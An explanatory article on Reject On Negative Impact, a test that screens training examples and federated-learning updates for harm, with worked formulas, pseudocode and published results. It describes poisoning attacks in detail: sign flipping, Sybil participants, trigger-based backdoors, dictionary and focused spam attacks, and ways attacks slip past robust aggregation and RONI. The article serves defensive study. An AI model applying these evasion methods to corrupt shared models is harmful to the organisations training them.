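# Record of Negative Impact (RONI) in federated learning: testing members' contributions for harm and building trust in a consortium

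## Federated learning between organisations and how a member can harm it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners keep separate. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends a coordinator, usually a central server, only the changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The coordinator averages these changes into a new shared model and sends it back to the owners for another round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, which hold photos and typed text that are often too private to upload. Banks and hospitals have since taken an interest, because competition or the law often stops them from sharing records.

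Because federated learning keeps each member's data private, a coordinator cannot open a member's files to check whether the labels are right or the records exist. Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) instead tests how a member's contribution affects the model. The coordinator measures the model's errors on labelled examples kept out of training, once with the contribution and once without it, and rejects the contribution if it makes the model measurably worse.

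### One round of training

Suppose five banks want a model that flags fraudulent payments, and each has seen some kinds of fraud but not others. Roth, Tickoo and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE*, simulated a case very close to this. The team, from NVIDIA, J.P. Morgan, BNY, Royal Bank of Canada and the security firm DeepTempo, gave each of five simulated banks 200,000 synthetic transactions, about one in 180 of them fraudulent. They compared models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a model catches most frauds and raises few false alarms. Banks training alone averaged 0.643, while the federated model reached 0.903, close to the 0.925 of a model trained on all the data in one place. Most of the gain came from frauds that a bank had not seen in its own data. After federated training, banks whose data held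 mainly one type of fraud scored above 0.94 on another type. Every simulated bank was honest, so these figures are evidence of what a consortium stands to gain but don't show how it would cope with a bad member.

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps, which for the banks come to this:

1. The coordinator picks the members that will take part, here all five.
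2. It sends them the current model.
3. Each bank trains the model further on its own transactions and works out the difference between the new parameters and the old. That difference is its update.
4. The coordinator collects the updates and averages them, giving more weight to banks with more data.
5. It adds the average to the old model, and the next round starts from the result.

As a formula, with *w* for the model's parameters:

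wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ,ₜ

Here t is the round number, Δₖ,ₜ is the update from member k, nₖ is the number of training examples it has, and n is the total over all members taking part. McMahan and colleagues wrote the rule as an average of the members' whole models. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) writes it with updates, as here. The two versions agree because the weights nₖ/n add up to one, so averaging the new models gives the same result as adding the average update to the old model.

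A small example with invented numbers shows the weakness. The five banks hold equal amounts of data, so each has a weight of one fifth. Suppose honest training at every bank would raise a parameter by 0.02. If the fifth bank sends −0.08 instead, the average is (4 × 0.02 − 0.08) / 5 = 0, and the parameter does not move. If it sends −0.58, the parameter falls by 0.1. The formula does not limit the size of an update. Fung and colleagues point out that a member can also increase its weight by generating more data or cloning what it has, which inflates its example count.

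### Five banks or a billion phones

Federated learning uses the same formula across phones as across organisations such as banks, but the two settings differ in most other ways. Avent and colleagues put the typical size of a federation at 2 to 100 members for organisations and up to 10 billion for phones. A phone probably takes part in a given training task at most once, and the coordinator has no identifier by which to recognise it. In any round, 5% or more of the chosen phones are likely to drop out. An organisation has a name, can take part in every round, and can carry information over from one round to the next. A coordinator of phones may therefore be able to test a single update, but it cannot build up a history of the sender. A consortium, meaning a fixed and identified group of organisations that train a model together, can test each update and also build up a history of each member.

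Whoever runs the server in a consortium holds considerable power, according to *The governance of federated learning*, a 2025 commentary by Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci that draws on discussions with 15 experts from health, finance and energy. That party controls how and when updates are combined and can affect the model's accuracy and bias, so members have to trust it before they join. Barbereau and colleagues say that firms that ordinarily compete, such as banks and insurers, may still cooperate on a shared problem. They also expect members with more data or a larger market share to press their advantage when the group settles its rules. RONI would add to the server operator's power, since the party that runs the test decides whose updates are included.

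In September 2025, Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported experiments in federated learning with 13 financial institutions, including ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo (Swift, 2025). A federated model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

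### What a bad member can do

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data or updates. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, classifies attacks by where the attacker intervenes (in the data or in the update) and by what the attacker wants. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse in general. One of the crudest is sign flipping, in which the attacker computes an honest update, reverses its sign and multiplies it by some factor. In the example above, the fifth bank turned an honest update of 0.02 into −0.08 by reversing its sign and multiplying it by four.

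A targeted attack changes the model's answers on chosen inputs while affecting its other answers as little as possible. A bank, or a criminal with access to its systems, could relabel one type of fraud as legitimate in the bank's training data so that the shared model learns to accept it. A backdoor is a narrower attack that makes the model give wrong answers only when a particular trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carries a certain sticker. For the banks, the trigger might be an odd amount combined with a certain payment reference. The model would classify every other payment normally, so the backdoor would be hard to notice from its ordinary performance.

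One party can multiply its influence by secretly controlling several participants, which security researchers call Sybils. Fung and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits across ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit, then added attackers whose data consisted of 1s labelled as 7s. With one attacker, the trained model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, it classified 96.2% of them as 7s and none correctly. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only slightly, from 90.2% without an attack to 88.8% with two attackers.

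The split of the data accounts for much of this. Only one of the ten honest participants had any 1s, so two attackers outweighed it two to one. If all ten had held some 1s, the attack would have needed more Sybils. But five banks that each have data on a different kind of fraud are in much the same position. A consortium gets some protection from vetting its members, because a fake bank is harder to create than a fake phone user. However, two subsidiaries of one group could still act together, and an intruder could take over the systems of members that joined in good faith.

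Members can also cause harm by accident. A bank may record every disputed payment as fraud, or a software fault may swap two columns. *FedRN* (2022) describes a way for members to deal with wrong labels locally. Each member uses its own model and those of a few reliable neighbours to estimate how likely each training example is to be correctly labelled, and discards those that do not score above one half. Without this filtering, an update from badly labelled data can do the same damage as a poisoned one. RONI measures the damage and not its cause, so a rejection does not prove that a member acted in bad faith.

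A free rider receives the shared model while contributing little or nothing. Avent and colleagues consider this a particular worry among business competitors, who may fear that their data will improve the product of a rival that contributed less. In the example above, a fifth bank that sends an update of zero reduces the parameter's increase from 0.02 to 0.016. The model still improves, and the main harm is that the other four banks become less willing to continue.

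### Telling harm from difference

Honest members also disagree, because their data differ. Statisticians call data IID, for "independent and identically distributed", when every example is an independent draw from the same source. McMahan and colleagues state the condition in terms of loss, which measures how wrong a model's predictions are. If examples were distributed among members at random, each member's average loss would on expectation equal the loss over everybody's data. With non-IID data that no longer holds, and one member's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall loss. Avent and colleagues list several ways data can be non-IID. Members may see different inputs. In the simulation by Roth and colleagues, the average transaction was about $25,000 at one bank and $1.77 million at another. Members may also see different proportions of each label, or the same label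 may cover different cases, such as stolen cards at one bank and forged invoices at another. Two members may label identical cases differently, and some members have far more data than others. These differences are the reason for a fraud consortium, since a bank joins to learn about frauds it has not met, but they also mean that a valuable update can look strange because it reflects fraud the other members have not seen.

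A coordinator can judge an update by testing the model on a validation set, which is a set of labelled examples kept out of training. However, the coordinator usually has no data of its own. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) assumes that the server has a private validation set, and its server pays members whose updates pass and rejects the rest. Fung and colleagues designed their defence on the assumption that no such set exists. Even with a validation set, accuracy can be misleading. Only about 0.55% of the simulated banks' transactions were fraudulent, so a model that never flagged anything would be right more than 99% of the time and catch no fraud. A single overall figure is also not enough, and GovTech Singapore's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* advises federated projects to report results for each participant alongside the global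 results, where rules permit.

Robust aggregation needs no validation set. The coordinator replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers, such as the median of the members' values for each parameter, or a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. If four banks send 0.02 and one sends −0.58, both rules give 0.02, and the attack fails. Another rule, Multi-Krum, discards a preset number of updates that lie far from the others. Fung and colleagues note that it needs an estimate of the number of attackers in advance and can withstand at most 33%, which means one of five banks. Attackers have adapted to such rules with methods like "A Little is Enough", described by Zhang and colleagues, in which a few members make changes small enough to hide within the normal spread of honest updates. A rule that limits outliers will also limit the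 update from the one bank that knows about forged invoices. RONI is a better test of that bank's update because it measures whether the model gets worse with it, though the result depends on the quality of the validation set.

### Rejecting an update and keeping a record

The name RONI comes from spam filtering. In the 2008 paper *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues called their test of individual training emails "Reject On Negative Impact". Fung and colleagues call the same test "Reject on Negative Influence" and cite a 2010 article by some of the same researchers. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) applied the idea to members' models as "Error Rate based Rejection", and *FedGraM* (2025) describes the same procedure under the name RONI. The similarly named "Negative Contribution-based Rejection"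 in *FedIDM* (2026) is a different method, which compares the direction of each update with that of a reference update and does not measure validation error.

One web search and one search of research preprints in December 2026 found no published use of the phrase "Record of Negative Impact". These limited searches do not prove that nobody has used it, but there is no basis for treating it as the established meaning of RONI. Such a record would still be worth having, and it differs from the published test.

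The coordinator computes an impact score for each contribution, the validation error with the update minus the error without it, and rejects the update if the score is above a set threshold. Rejection affects only that update, and the next round can proceed as if the member had not failed the test. A record preserves the result for later rounds. *Dancing in the Dark* (2018) describes a partial version of such a record, in a system where members must solve a computational puzzle to contribute. When a member's RONI score crosses the threshold, its puzzle becomes harder, so a failed test has a lasting effect. A server can also keep a record without testing for harm. In *Towards Node Liability in Federated Learning* (2021), the server logs how far each participant's updates lie from the average model throughout training. This log can be used to identify participants whose updates were unusual,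 but not to determine whether they did harm.

A full impact record would hold each member's impact scores over many rounds, and the consortium would use them to decide the member's weight, reward or membership. Errors would then have more serious consequences than when a failed test leads only to rejection. A bank that fails one test by bad luck loses one round's influence, and such luck should even out over many rounds. But if the test is biased against that bank's kind of data, the errors will repeatedly lower its scores, and a longer record will make the evidence against an honest member look stronger.

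## The original test: rejecting training examples that hurt a spam filter

RONI began as a defence for SpamBayes, an email filter with more than 700,000 downloads when Nelson and colleagues attacked it in 2008. SpamBayes learns from examples of spam and "ham" (legitimate email). An organisation might retrain it every week on all the mail its staff receive, so outsiders can add training examples by emailing the staff. Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker could write anything in the body of a message but had little control over its headers. They also assumed that the victim would always label the attacker's messages as spam. This label helps the attacker, because both of their attacks work by getting ordinary words into the spam examples.

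### How one email changes the filter

SpamBayes starts by giving each word *w* a raw spam score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = r_spam(w) / (r_spam(w) + r_ham(w))

Here r_spam(w) is the fraction of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and r_ham(w) is the same fraction for ham. If the set is half spam, P(w) is simply the share of emails containing the word that were spam. A word that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, so the filter pulls its score towards a default value x:

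f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull. To classify a new email, SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 of the email's most informative words into one score. By default, an email scoring 0.15 or less is ham, one scoring above 0.9 is spam, and anything in between is "unsure".

Suppose the training set has ten ham and ten spam emails, and "meeting" appears in two of the ham emails and none of the spam. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the word's score is 0.17. One new spam email containing the word raises the score to 0.36. In a training set 500 times as large, with "meeting" in 1,000 ham emails, the same new email would leave the score below 0.01. RONI therefore tests emails on small training sets, where a single email has an effect large enough to measure.

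### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends emails that contain a whole dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it treats almost every word a colleague might write as more suspicious. The filter starts to block legitimate mail, the user turns it off, and the attacker's advertisements get through. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in Usenet discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and misspellings. With 101 such emails added to an inbox of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

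The attacker sent about 1% of the emails in the inbox but a far larger share of the words. When the Usenet messages made up 2% of the emails, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A length limit would catch messages like these, although Nelson and colleagues think attackers could adapt to it.

The focused attack blocks one expected message and has little effect on other mail. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants a customer to miss a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival firm, its products and its employees. The guesses don't have to be very accurate, because words that the attacker misses become only slightly less suspicious. In a test with 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in each target email changed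 the classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

### The 2008 pilot

Nelson and colleagues tried out RONI on a spam filter. For each email under test, they drew 20 training emails and 50 validation emails at random from the inbox. They trained the filter on the 20, then on the 20 plus the email under test, and counted how many more validation emails the second version got wrong. They did this for five random draws and averaged the results.

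The experiment used 120 ordinary spam emails and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each variant. Training on any dictionary email reduced the number of ham emails the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam email reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers would have caught every attack email and flagged no ordinary spam.

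The result is less certain than a perfect score suggests. A filter trained on 20 emails is very unstable. About half of the 50 validation emails were ham, so a loss of 4.4 means that training on one ordinary spam email could make the filter misclassify more than a sixth of the ham. Nelson and colleagues, who described the experiments as preliminary, also found the gap in the same emails they would have used to set the threshold. They did not try the test on any ham, so the pilot could not show how often it would reject legitimate mail. The test also failed to distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary ones.

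### A threshold set from the data

A threshold between 4.4 and 6.8 might not suit another filter, or even SpamBayes with a larger training set. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, used ordinary emails to work out how much change is normal. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with an inbox of about 1,000 labelled emails, half of them spam. Set aside 25 ham and 25 spam emails as a calibration set.
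2. From the other 950, draw three pairs of sets, each with 100 training emails and 100 validation emails (the article calls the latter a quiz set). An email can appear in more than one pair, but not twice in the same pair.
3. Train a "before" classifier on each training set.
4. Add the candidate email to each training set and train an "after" classifier.
5. Run both classifiers on the validation set of their pair. Record the change in the number of ham emails classified correctly and, separately, the change for spam. Average each change over the three pairs.
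6. Put every calibration email through steps 4 and 5, then find the median and standard deviation of the changes.
7. Reject the candidate if either of its average changes is more than three standard deviations below the calibration median.

In symbols, with m for the median and σ for the standard deviation, the test rejects a candidate z if

Δ_ham(z) < m_ham − 3σ_ham or Δ_spam(z) < m_spam − 3σ_spam

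Δ is the number of correct classifications gained, so a harmful email has a negative Δ. The impact score defined earlier has the opposite sign because it counts errors. If adding a calibration email reduces correct ham classifications by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9, the ham threshold is −0.2 − 3 × 0.9 = −2.9. The test then accepts a candidate with a ham Δ of −2 and rejects one with a ham Δ of −5.

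Counting ham and spam separately makes the test more sensitive. When attack emails containing the English dictionary made up 1% of the inbox, the share of ham classified correctly fell from 97% to 66%. The share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 98%, because the filter had become more likely to label any email as spam. Averaged over equal numbers of ham and spam, accuracy would have fallen only from 88.5% to 82%, which hides most of the damage to legitimate mail.

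The procedure assumes the initial inbox is clean. Suppose the changes for 49 calibration emails average zero with a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold near −3. If the fiftieth is a dictionary email with a change of −10, the standard deviation rises to about 1.7 and the threshold drops to about −5, so more attacks get through. Many later defences also need clean data. *SAGE* (2026) lists several that use 100 or 1,000 verified examples, and De-Pois, which uses a fifth of the training data by default. De-Pois's accuracy fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrank towards 0.5%.

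### Results with and without an attack

Barreno and colleagues first ran the test on 1,000 further emails, none of them attacks. It rejected 2.8% of the ham and 3.1% of the spam. If the changes followed a bell curve, only about 0.13% of ordinary emails would fall below each threshold, or about 0.3% for the two together, which is a tenth of the actual rate. Either extreme changes are much more common than a bell curve implies, or 50 calibration emails are too few to place the thresholds accurately.

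They then trained one filter on all 1,000 emails and another on only those that had passed. The second classified 95% of ham correctly, compared with 97% for the first (the article also gives this figure as 98%), and 87% of spam, compared with 80%. The gain on spam surprised them, since they had expected the loss of useful examples to make the filter worse. They attribute it to ordinary emails that resemble attacks and confuse the filter more than they help it. The second filter may still be worse for users, because the share of ham marked as spam or unsure nearly doubled, from 2.5% to 4.9%, and a legitimate email in the wrong folder can do more harm than an advertisement in the inbox.

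RONI rejected every dictionary attack email of every kind. Without the test, an idealised version of the attack, using every possible word, left only 4.6% of ham correctly classified, and the Usenet version left 47%. Each attack email's effect on the error rates was more than five standard deviations from the median, well past the threshold of three. After RONI removed these emails, the filter again classified 95% of ham and 87% of spam correctly.

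The test missed most of the emails in the focused attack. It removed 7% of them when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed every word. The table gives averages over 35 attacks, in which attack emails again made up 1% of the inbox.

| Share of the target's words guessed | Targets classified as ham, without RONI | Targets classified as ham, with RONI |
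| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

RONI helped most against the best-informed attackers, but even they still kept about four targets in five from being recognised as ham.

### Why the focused attack escaped

An attack email raises the scores of the words it contains, and a validation email changes category only if it shares enough of those words. Every email shares words with an attack email that contains an entire dictionary. But the names of one firm's products and staff may appear in none of the 100 validation emails. The "before" and "after" classifiers then make almost the same errors, so the attack email looks harmless until the bid arrives. A better-informed attacker uses more of the target's words, including common ones that other emails share. This is probably why the test caught more of the attacks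 that guessed every word.

More validation emails would help only if some of them resembled the target. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes an extension called tRONI, which checks for misclassification of the targets themselves, but the defender has to know what they are. A company that expects bids could add old ones to its validation set, especially if bids follow a common template. It could not do that for every message somebody might want to block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, still calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and the same difficulty arises when an attacker targets a federated model.

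An attacker can also evade RONI by spreading the damage over many examples. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) points out that RONI had some success with spam because one email can hold every word in the dictionary. In other settings, each example has a small effect, so none crosses the threshold even if together they ruin the model. The paper tested RONI on models that predict a number, such as a house price, using attack examples that resembled the honest data. In one case, the model's error was 18% higher with RONI than with no defence. The paper was promoting a rival method, but its explanation follows from RONI's design, which tests one example at a time.

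### Computing cost and new kinds of data

RONI made training about a hundred times slower in the experiments by Barreno and colleagues. To test 1,000 candidates and 50 calibration emails on three pairs of sets, the defender trains 3,150 "after" classifiers on 101 emails each. That means processing about 318,000 emails, where ordinary training would process 1,000, and each classifier is then tested on 100 validation emails. The researchers had neither optimised their code nor run it in parallel, and they thought it could run faster. SpamBayes only counts words, so a faster version could add the candidate to the existing counts instead of retraining from scratch.

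Most models have no such shortcut. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) calls RONI "sample-inefficient". NIST, which mistakenly calls it "Region of Non-Interest", notes that later methods of cleaning training data need less computation. The problem is smaller in federated learning, because members train their own updates and the coordinator only has to test the effect of each one.

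Barreno and colleagues also warned that RONI could slow learning. When a user correctly labels a new type of spam, the test may reject it because it differs from earlier spam and looks more like some legitimate mail. Suppose spammers start sending fake invoices. Training on one raises the spam scores of "invoice" and "payment", and the filter may then misclassify some genuine invoices in the validation set. If the validation set contains no fake invoices, the test measures this harm but not the benefit of catching the new spam. The researchers said that the effect was hard to quantify and might not matter in practice.

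Later work on other defences suggests that rejecting legitimate examples can harm small groups. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied recent methods that remove or limit training examples and updates that stand out from the rest. These methods also removed legitimate examples from small groups, and in one experiment accuracy on the worst-served group fell from 55% to 41%. This evidence is indirect because RONI tests for damage rather than unusual data.

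We can't answer the question from the rejection rate of about 3% either. Barreno and colleagues drew the candidates, the training emails and the validation emails from the same collection, so few of the candidates can have been new kinds of email. A more direct experiment would keep one type of spam out of the initial inbox, offer correctly labelled examples of it as candidates, and count how many the test rejects.

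## Scoring a member's update by comparing the model with and without it

In federated learning, RONI tests a member's update instead of an email. The coordinator builds models from different combinations of updates and measures each model's performance on the validation set. Fung and colleagues wrote in August 2018 that nobody had applied RONI to federated learning before. A very similar score had appeared three months earlier in *Zeno* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), which deals with faulty machines in distributed training.

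The coordinator can compare the current model before and after adding only the member's update, or compare a model that combines all the updates with one that leaves out that member's. The two methods sometimes give different results for the same member.

### Adding one update or leaving one out

As in the averaging formula, w is the current model, Δₖ is the update from member k, and nₖ/n is that member's share of the training examples. L is a model's loss on the validation set, though the coordinator can use the error rate instead. The add-one score compares the current model with the same model after a single update:

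add-one scoreₖ = L(w + β · Δₖ) − L(w)

Here β sets how much of the update to apply. The leave-one-out score compares the full aggregate with the aggregate of everybody else's updates:

w_all = w + Σⱼ (nⱼ / n) · Δⱼ

w_without k = w + Σⱼ≠ₖ (nⱼ / (n − nₖ)) · Δⱼ

leave-one-out scoreₖ = L(w_all) − L(w_without k)

With either version, a positive score means harm.

The denominator n − nₖ makes the remaining weights add up to one. If five banks have equal amounts of data and the coordinator leaves one out, the weight of each of the others rises from a fifth to a quarter. If the weights stayed at a fifth, the model would take a step only four fifths as long, and the score would mix the effect of the missing update with the effect of a shorter step.

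With plain averaging, the coordinator can compute the average without member k directly from the full average. If A is the weighted average of all the updates and member k's update Δₖ has weight pₖ = nₖ/n, the average without it is (A − pₖΔₖ) / (1 − pₖ). With a median or another robust rule, the coordinator has to run the whole rule again for each member.

One round of the leave-one-out test looks like this, with τ for the rejection threshold:

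```
total = sum of n[k] over all members
full  = w + sum over all k of (n[k] / total) * update[k]
base  = loss(full, validation_set)

for each member k:
    rest     = total - n[k]
    without  = w + sum over j ≠ k of (n[j] / rest) * update[j]
    score[k] = base - loss(without, validation_set)

kept = all members with score[k] <= τ
if kept is empty:
    leave w unchanged
else:
    kept_total = sum of n[k] over kept
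    w = w + sum over k in kept of (n[k] / kept_total) * update[k]
```

Each score measures the effect of removing one member's update while keeping all the others. If several members fail, the coordinator should also evaluate the model built from the remaining updates, because the loop has not tested that combination.

### A model with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter that starts at 0 and should be 1. The loss is the parameter's squared distance from 1. Four members with equal weights send updates of 1.0, 0.9, 1.1 and −2.0. The average is 0.25, so the full aggregate has a loss of (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. Without the last update, the average is 1.0 and the loss is 0, so that update has a leave-one-out score of +0.5625. The table shows the scores for all four updates. The add-one scores use β = 1, and the current model has a loss of 1.

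| Update | Average without it | Loss without it | Leave-one-out score | Add-one score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | −0.4375 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.934 | −0.372 | −0.99 |
| 1.1 | −0.033 | 1.068 | −0.505 | −0.99 |
| −2.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.5625 | +8.00 |

Both versions identify −2.0 as the only harmful update, but they rank different updates as the most helpful. The add-one score ranks 1.0 highest because 1.0 takes the parameter exactly to its ideal value. The leave-one-out score ranks 1.1 highest because 1.1 cancels slightly more of the damage from −2.0.

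Leave-one-out scores therefore depend on who else takes part. The update 1.1 scores −0.505 alongside the attacker's −2.0. Once the coordinator has removed −2.0, the other three updates average exactly 1, and leaving out 1.1 would raise the loss by only 0.0025, so its score becomes −0.0025. An impact record built from these scores would partly reflect what other members had done.

Add-one scores avoid this problem, but they depend on β. For example, an honest member might send an update of 2.5, which points the right way but is too long. With β = 1, the loss rises from 1 to 2.25 and the update looks harmful. But in a group of four, that update has a weight of only a quarter. With β = 1/4, the parameter moves to 0.625, the loss falls to 0.14, and the update looks helpful. The member's actual weight, nₖ/n, is a reasonable default for β.

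The same effect appears in large models. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, which uses add-one scores to pay strangers for helping to train a language model over the internet. Gauntlet scores each update with a smaller step than it uses for training. Larger steps made more updates look harmful and gave less consistent rankings.

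### Papers that use the opposite sign

Many papers subtract in the other order, so that a positive score means improvement. *Dancing in the Dark* subtracts the error after an update from the error before it. Gauntlet does the same with loss. It defines an update as the old parameters minus the new ones, so its formula subtracts the update from the model. Multiplying either score by −1 converts it to the convention used here.

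Xie and colleagues use the opposite sign too, and subtract a penalty for large updates. Converted, their score is

L(w − γu) − L(w) + ρ‖u‖²

where u is the worker's gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest), γ is the learning rate, ‖u‖ is the gradient's length, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. If two updates change the loss equally, the longer one gets the worse score. The reasoning is that a small faulty update does less damage and is easier for correct updates to cancel.

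The last step of the pseudocode in *Dancing in the Dark* penalises a member whose running total rises above a threshold. Under the paper's sign convention, this would punish the members who help most, so the step is worth checking before copying the pseudocode. The accompanying text describes a negative threshold, which makes sense.

### Rejection by error and by loss

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* tested leave-one-out scores against attacks designed to defeat robust aggregation. Its scores follow the same sign convention as those in this section. Error Rate based Rejection (ERR) scores each member by the change in error rate, and Loss Function based Rejection (LFR) by the change in loss. Both then remove the c members with the highest scores, where c is the largest number of attackers the coordinator expects.

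The experiment had 100 members, and the attacker controlled 20 of them. The members trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the coordinator had 100 validation examples. The attacker knew only the data and models of the members it controlled, and used them to push the shared model away from where honest training would have taken it. One version of the attack targeted the trimmed mean, and another targeted Krum, a rule that adopts the single member's model closest to its neighbours. The table gives the final model's error rate on test data.

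| Aggregation rule | Attack designed for | No attack | Attack, no rejection | With ERR | With LFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Median | Krum | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Krum | Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

LFR completely undid the trimmed-mean attack, while ERR barely helped the trimmed mean and made the median rule worse. Under the Krum attack, neither method brought the Krum rule's error close to its rate without an attack. Removing every member that failed either test lowered the error to 0.48, still more than three times that rate. The paper attributes the cases where rejection raised the error to the removal of honest members. Because each test removes a fixed 20 members, it removes an honest member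 for every attacker it misses.

Loss probably did better because it can change when the error rate does not. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Suppose the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.7 without an update and 0.6 with it. The model is right both times, so the error rate stays the same. But the loss rises from 0.357 to 0.511, which gives the update a positive score.

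The error rate on 100 examples can also change only in steps of one percentage point. When each of 100 members has about 1% of the weight, leaving one out often changes none of the model's answers. Many members then tie at zero, and ERR's choice among them is more or less arbitrary.

Loss also has a weakness, because a single example can dominate it. If the model gives the labelled answer a probability of 0.001, perhaps because the label is wrong, that example has a loss of 6.9 and adds 0.069 to the average over 100 examples. Capping the loss per example would limit this effect.

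### Noise in a small validation set

An impact score is an estimate, because the validation set is only a sample of the inputs the model will meet. Suppose that including an update makes the model wrong on a share b of inputs that it would otherwise get right, and right on a share c that it would otherwise get wrong. The true impact on the error rate is b − c. With m validation examples drawn at random, the measured score varies around that value with a standard deviation of

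√((b + c − (b − c)²) / m)

If b is 2.5% and c is 2%, the update raises the error rate by half a percentage point. With 100 validation examples, the score's standard deviation is 2.1 points, so its sign is little better than chance at showing whether the update is harmful. The coordinator would need about 7,200 examples for the true impact to be two standard deviations above zero.

A member that does more damage is easier to identify, but rare classes make identification harder. In the simulated fraud data described earlier, 1,000 randomly chosen transactions would contain only five or six frauds. If the model's answer changed on one of them, the measured fraud detection rate would change by almost 20 percentage points.

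Noise is also a problem early in training, when all the models are still poor. *FedGraM* compared members' models in the fifth round of an attacked training run and found that accuracy on 100 examples was a poor guide to which models were malicious.

Xie and colleagues seem to contradict this. They scored updates on only four examples, and their method still trained an image classifier with 20 workers, even when most of them were faulty. Their proof allows a single example if the coordinator draws a new one each round after the updates arrive, so attackers cannot tailor their updates to it. But the proof covers the model's average progress over many steps and does not guarantee that any worker's score is accurate. Training a good model can tolerate very noisy scores, but a consortium that uses the scores to judge its members needs many more examples.

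In Gauntlet, Lidin and colleagues found that a participant following the same strategy could get very different scores in adjacent rounds. Rankings within a round were more informative, and participants who had processed more data tended to rank higher. In a simulation, the system distinguished a participant with twice the usual amount of data from an ordinary one and identified another whose model was three steps out of date, but neither was trying to poison the model.

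### The cost of testing every member

Both versions of the score need K + 1 evaluations per round, one for each of the K members and one for the baseline model. With five banks and a validation set of 10,000 transactions, the coordinator makes 60,000 predictions per round. Each simulated bank had 200,000 training transactions, so the test would add little to the total work. The work of scoring grows in proportion to the number of members, whereas Krum's grows with the square of that number because it compares every pair of updates.

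The computing time needed for scoring becomes a serious constraint with very large models. Gauntlet's first live run trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. In each round, it combined updates from the 15 highest-rated participants, but there was time to score only five participants. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of score for a model with 72 billion parameters, again testing only some of the participants on small batches of data. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2 model from 2023.

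These runs show that the comparison is practical at a large scale, but they are weak evidence that it stops attackers, because neither paper reports a controlled poisoning experiment. When a system tests only some updates, it accepts others based on their senders' past scores. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant with a good rating could send one enormous update and disrupt training before its rating fell. Both runs therefore also rescaled updates so that none could dominate because of its size.

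A coordinator can also save work by testing all members but only in some rounds. The system in *Dancing in the Dark* chooses its test rounds at random, with a probability of 0.1 in the experiments. A request for a test update looks exactly like an ordinary request, so attackers can't tell when they are being tested and behave well only then. A consortium has less need to save work this way, since it can usually score every member in every round.

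### How many updates to reject

ERR, LFR and the method in *Zeno* all require the coordinator to decide in advance how many updates to drop. If a consortium of five banks sets the number at one, the coordinator rejects one update in every round, even when all five banks are honest. If two banks attack in the same round, the coordinator accepts at least one of their updates.

Setting the number high for safety has a price. The guarantee that Xie and colleagues prove for identically distributed data contains a noise term proportional to

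(b − q + 1)(m − q) / (m − b)²

where m is now the number of workers, q is the number of faulty ones, and b is the number dropped, which must be at least q. With 20 workers of whom four are faulty, dropping 12 instead of four makes this term 36 times as large.

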